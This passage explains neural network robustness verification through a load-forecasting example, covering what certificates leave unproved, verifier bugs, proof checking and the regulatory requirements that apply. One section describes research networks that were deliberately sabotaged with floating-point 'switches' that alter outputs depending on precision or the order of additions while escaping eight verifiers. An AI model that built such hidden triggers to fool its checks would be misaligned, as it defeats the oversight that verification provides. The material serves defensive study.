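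One option is to test every allowed prompt. If the readings have one decimal place, an error of up to 2 MW in either direction allows 41 values for each. Three readings give 68,921 prompts, which is few enough to test one by one. A window of 96 readings gives about 10¹⁵⁵. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. In the worst case, the number of queries needed by a sound verifier that can only query the model is proportional to the number of allowed prompts.

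Another option is to perturb the vectors that represent the text inside the model. Bound propagation can work as usual on these vectors, but the distance between two of them may not reflect the difference between two meter readings. A box around the vectors for "110" may leave out those for "109" and include points that match no text. Written descriptions are harder still, because nobody has defined what a 2% change means for a sentence such as "a heatwave is likely on Thursday".

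For each sentence in the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns several versions with the same meaning into vectors, and the box is the smallest one that contains those vectors. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the network it checked is a small classifier with 128 hidden units that takes the vectors as input. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the vectors, or any rewording that falls outside the box.

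Researchers have also begun to verify language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes for this, and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to stay sound. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes can alter the next word or word fragment predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method enlarges its estimated ranges by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, sampling and attacks exposed no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the main certification rate was 40%, down from 54% with a factor of 1.5. Because the factor is justified by tests, these certificates are weaker than a sound verifier's proofs. Even a sound proof of this kind would cover only the next fragment, and a language model may need several fragments to write one number in its forecast.

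## What does a robustness certificate leave unproved?

A utility's load forecast can be bad even if a verifier proves that meter errors of up to 2 MW never move it by more than 4.8 MW. The proof covers one model and one set of errors, but the forecast also depends on the model's accuracy, the data preparation and the machine that runs the whole process.

### Steady but wrong

A robust forecaster can be inaccurate. Windmann and colleagues' sensor-fault benchmark includes a simple method that repeats the values from 24 hours earlier. On road traffic data, even the most damaging fault raised this method's squared error by only 21%. But its error on clean data was 2.8 times that of PatchTST, a transformer that was more sensitive to faults.

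The remedy is to measure the forecast error on clean data and report it next to the certificate. The utility has to keep measuring it, because demand patterns change and a proof about meter errors doesn't cover those changes.

### The next window

A local proof covers only one window of data, so it no longer applies when the next reading arrives. One remedy is to run the verifier again on every new window. Pal and colleagues' verifier needed 36 seconds per window for 1% noise in every battery input, so a year of hourly windows would take about 88 hours of computing. That is feasible, but 36 seconds is too long for a controller that updates every second.

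The check will fail or time out on some windows, so the system needs a fallback. A linear forecaster is a natural choice because its bound holds for every window. The alternative to checking each window is to prove a property over wide input ranges in advance, which is usually much harder.

### Faults and processing steps that the proof leaves out

The actual fault may lie outside the perturbation set. Engineers can check past incidents by testing whether each corrupted window falls inside the set. They don't know the true value of a new reading, but they can compare it with one from a second meter. If the proof assumes each meter is accurate to within 2 MW and the two differ by more than 4 MW, at least one reading violates that assumption.

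Data preparation can also turn a small error into a large one before the data reaches the model. Suppose a cleaning rule replaces the latest reading with the previous one whenever the two differ by more than 7 MW. The true readings of 100, 104 and 110 MW pass unchanged. If the two older meters read 2 MW too low, the last step becomes 8 MW, and the rule changes 110 to 102. The forecast then falls from 112.2 to 101.2 MW, a change of 11 MW, although no meter was off by more than 2 MW. The proven bound of 4.8 MW is still correct for the model alone.

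Constructed features cause a less visible problem. The load forecaster can also take the latest hourly change, d = x(t) − x(t−1), as an input:

forecast = 0.8x(t) + 0.7d + 0.2x(t−2).

This gives the same forecasts as before. But a verifier that alters the readings and keeps d fixed calculates a maximum forecast change of 2 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 2 MW, less than half the true maximum. Pal and colleagues' battery model has a similar input, the average voltage. A faulty voltage sensor would alter both the voltage feature and this average, but adding noise to the voltage feature alone leaves the average unchanged.

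The remedy is to apply the perturbation set to the raw readings and verify the preparation steps together with the model. Fixed scaling and the feature d are linear, so an engineer can add them as a first layer. The cleaning rule needs two cases, like a test in a decision tree. Filling gaps needs one case for each pattern of missing values, and a single unbroken gap in a window of 96 readings can occur in 4,656 ways. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues make the related point that processing steps before and after a network in a control loop must suit the verification method.

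### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer subtracts before it adds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding errors can invalidate verifiers' guarantees.

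In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums of this kind as hidden switches in a classifier of handwritten digits. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another depended on the order of additions, which software and hardware arrange for speed. On one graphics processor setup, it scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

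The researchers then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the switch that depends on precision. They also missed the hardest of three switches that depend on order, although none of the study's eight environments activated that switch.

These networks were sabotaged. In an honestly trained forecaster, rounding error is usually negligible, since a 32-bit number stores a load of 110 MW to within about 4 watts. The gap between a proved 4.8 MW and a tolerance of 5 MW would normally absorb the accumulated error, though that is a judgement and not a proof. A utility that buys its model from an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry.

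Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect a solution to require strong assumptions about the deployed system. If the system always adds numbers in the same known order, interval bounds computed in that order and with the system's rounding rules are valid for its actual outputs. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error.

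### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark. Those proofs were unsound because of an issue with an external solver, but no other tool found a counterexample that could have exposed them.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong label at chosen points and the right label at most others nearby. They ran strong attacks and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong. The set also includes problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false, but the version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks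 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* contains only false properties.

The test exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties when they split neurons. Both relied on the same library, which handled average pooling wrongly. Average pooling replaces stretches of data with their means, and the library treated each stretch as starting where the last one ended. A moving average of hourly load uses overlapping stretches, so a forecaster that smooths its input could have triggered the same bug. The developers have since fixed it, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if they share code.

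In the regular benchmarks of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Five tools, including Vibecheck, have none. The counts include false proofs, but also violations reported without a valid counterexample, which lose points but give no false assurance. Some of NeuralSAT's 94 cases, about 3% of the problems, may therefore not be false proofs. The counts can also be too low, because the organisers usually notice a false proof only when another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

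The 2026 rule requires a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, which reduces disputes but cannot end them. The organisers run each counterexample through a fixed version of a reference program. That program also rounds, so the verdict on a case extremely close to the limit can still depend on numerical details.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, unless the verifier also records a proof. For the two-input network, the proof would consist of the two cases from the section on exact methods, x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≥ x2, and the inequalities that bound the forecast in each. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the inequalities are right, regardless of how the verifier found them. According to *Neural Network Verification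 is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the main attraction of this approach is that engineers need to verify only the small checker instead of the large verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, but that researchers have already produced a certified proof checker.

The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. Verifiers that write proofs tend to record every intermediate result, which makes the proofs so large that they slow down both the verifier and the proof checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove the steps that the final proof doesn't use. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a work in progress, proposes proving the property for a simpler network and then proving that the simpler network's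 outputs cover those of the original.

The proofs also need a common format. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combine Marabou with a logic solver and write proofs in an existing standard format that an independent program can check. They report valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof doesn't account for rounding errors if it assumes exact real numbers.

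### Does certified robustness make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that it does not yet do so. Their argument concerns classifiers and runs roughly as follows:

1. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same. Computing it doesn't require the true label.
2. A model can therefore certify a wrong label, including one that an attacker caused. A classifier that gives every input the same label certifies all of them.
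3. Each certificate covers one kind of change, such as errors within a Euclidean ball. An attacker can choose another kind and needs only one that works.
4. An attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search for adversarial inputs.
5. Words such as "guarantee" may lead users to trust the model too much and neglect other protection.

They conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, and could even do harm.

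A robustness certificate can be useful without revealing whether an attack took place. Suppose the true readings are 100, 104 and 110 MW, and an attacker changes them to 102, 102 and 112 MW. The utility forecasts 117.0 MW from the altered readings, and nothing in the certificate shows that they are false. But if nobody can alter a reading by more than 2 MW, each true reading must lie within 2 MW of the one received. A certificate covering all readings in that range proves that the forecast from the true readings lies between 112.2 and 121.8 MW, and in this case it is 112.2 MW.

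Cullen and colleagues accept the equivalent point for classifiers, that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified limit. So the disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers stay within it. A certificate can't settle that, so the utility needs evidence from other sources, such as protected communication lines or a second meter.

Publishing certificates helps attackers mainly when the model is secret, because anyone who has the model can already compute its bounds. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access.

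They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They answer that a false sense of security could draw attention away from other defences. They support this claim about how people behave largely by analogy with privacy software, where companies have an incentive to advertise guarantees and keep the details vague. If they are right, that is a strong reason to state the perturbation set and tolerance with every certificate, but a weaker reason to do without certificates.

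### What tests can add

Tests can be run on models that verifiers can't handle, and they can find faults that verifiers can't. Windmann and colleagues' traffic forecasters, for example, take 82,752 input values (862 series over 96 hours), and one of them is Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model. A test can also run the complete software, including its data preparation and rounding.

For each fault p, the benchmark computes

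degradation = (mean squared error under fault p) / (mean squared error on clean data)

and reports the largest value over the eight faults, along with the clean error and the error under that worst fault. All three numbers are necessary. On the wind-turbine data, two models slightly beat a recurrent network on clean readings, but the recurrent network had the lowest error under its worst fault. Chronos-2 had the largest degradation of all seven forecasters on the traffic and transformer data. On the other two datasets its degradation was low, but its clean error was no better than that of simply repeating the last value.

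The benchmark also shows that a defence against one kind of fault may not help with another. Training on simulated attacks reduced degradation on the air-pollution and turbine data, where errors in the recorded values did the most damage, but increased it on the traffic data, where missing and frozen readings mattered more. Training on simulated sensor faults, chosen to differ from those in the test, did help on the traffic data. Averaging several models was the most consistent way to reduce error.

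"Worst" here means the worst type of fault, not the worst possible case, because the benchmark averages each fault's errors over its random severities. A fault that has no effect in 90% of draws and multiplies the error by ten in the rest has a degradation of only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The benchmark also tests one fault at a time and leaves out deliberate attacks. Windmann and colleagues state that the scores cannot be used to certify safety or set operating limits, and they call for further tests on faults recorded in the intended system.

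Recorded faults can support a statistical claim. If 3,000 independent faults, sampled as they occur in service, never push the forecast past its tolerance, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of such faults would do so. The claim no longer holds if the mix of faults changes, and it doesn't apply to an attacker, who has no reason to choose errors at random.

### What do the standard and the law require?

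ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding.

Fink and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 24029 and two related documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The recommended process begins with a risk analysis, which a safety engineer uses to derive a general requirement. A control engineer turns this requirement into specific limits, and a specialist in formal methods writes them as a property that a verifier can read. For a load-forecasting model, this process would set the tolerance and the perturbation set before anyone ran a verifier.

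Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which could include a load forecaster if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans or redundant equipment. They must also resist attempts to manipulate them, with measures against threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs where appropriate.

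Article 15 doesn't require formal proof or any other specific verification method. A provider could use a robustness certificate as evidence about adversarial inputs, but would need separate evidence about accuracy, backup plans and the training data.
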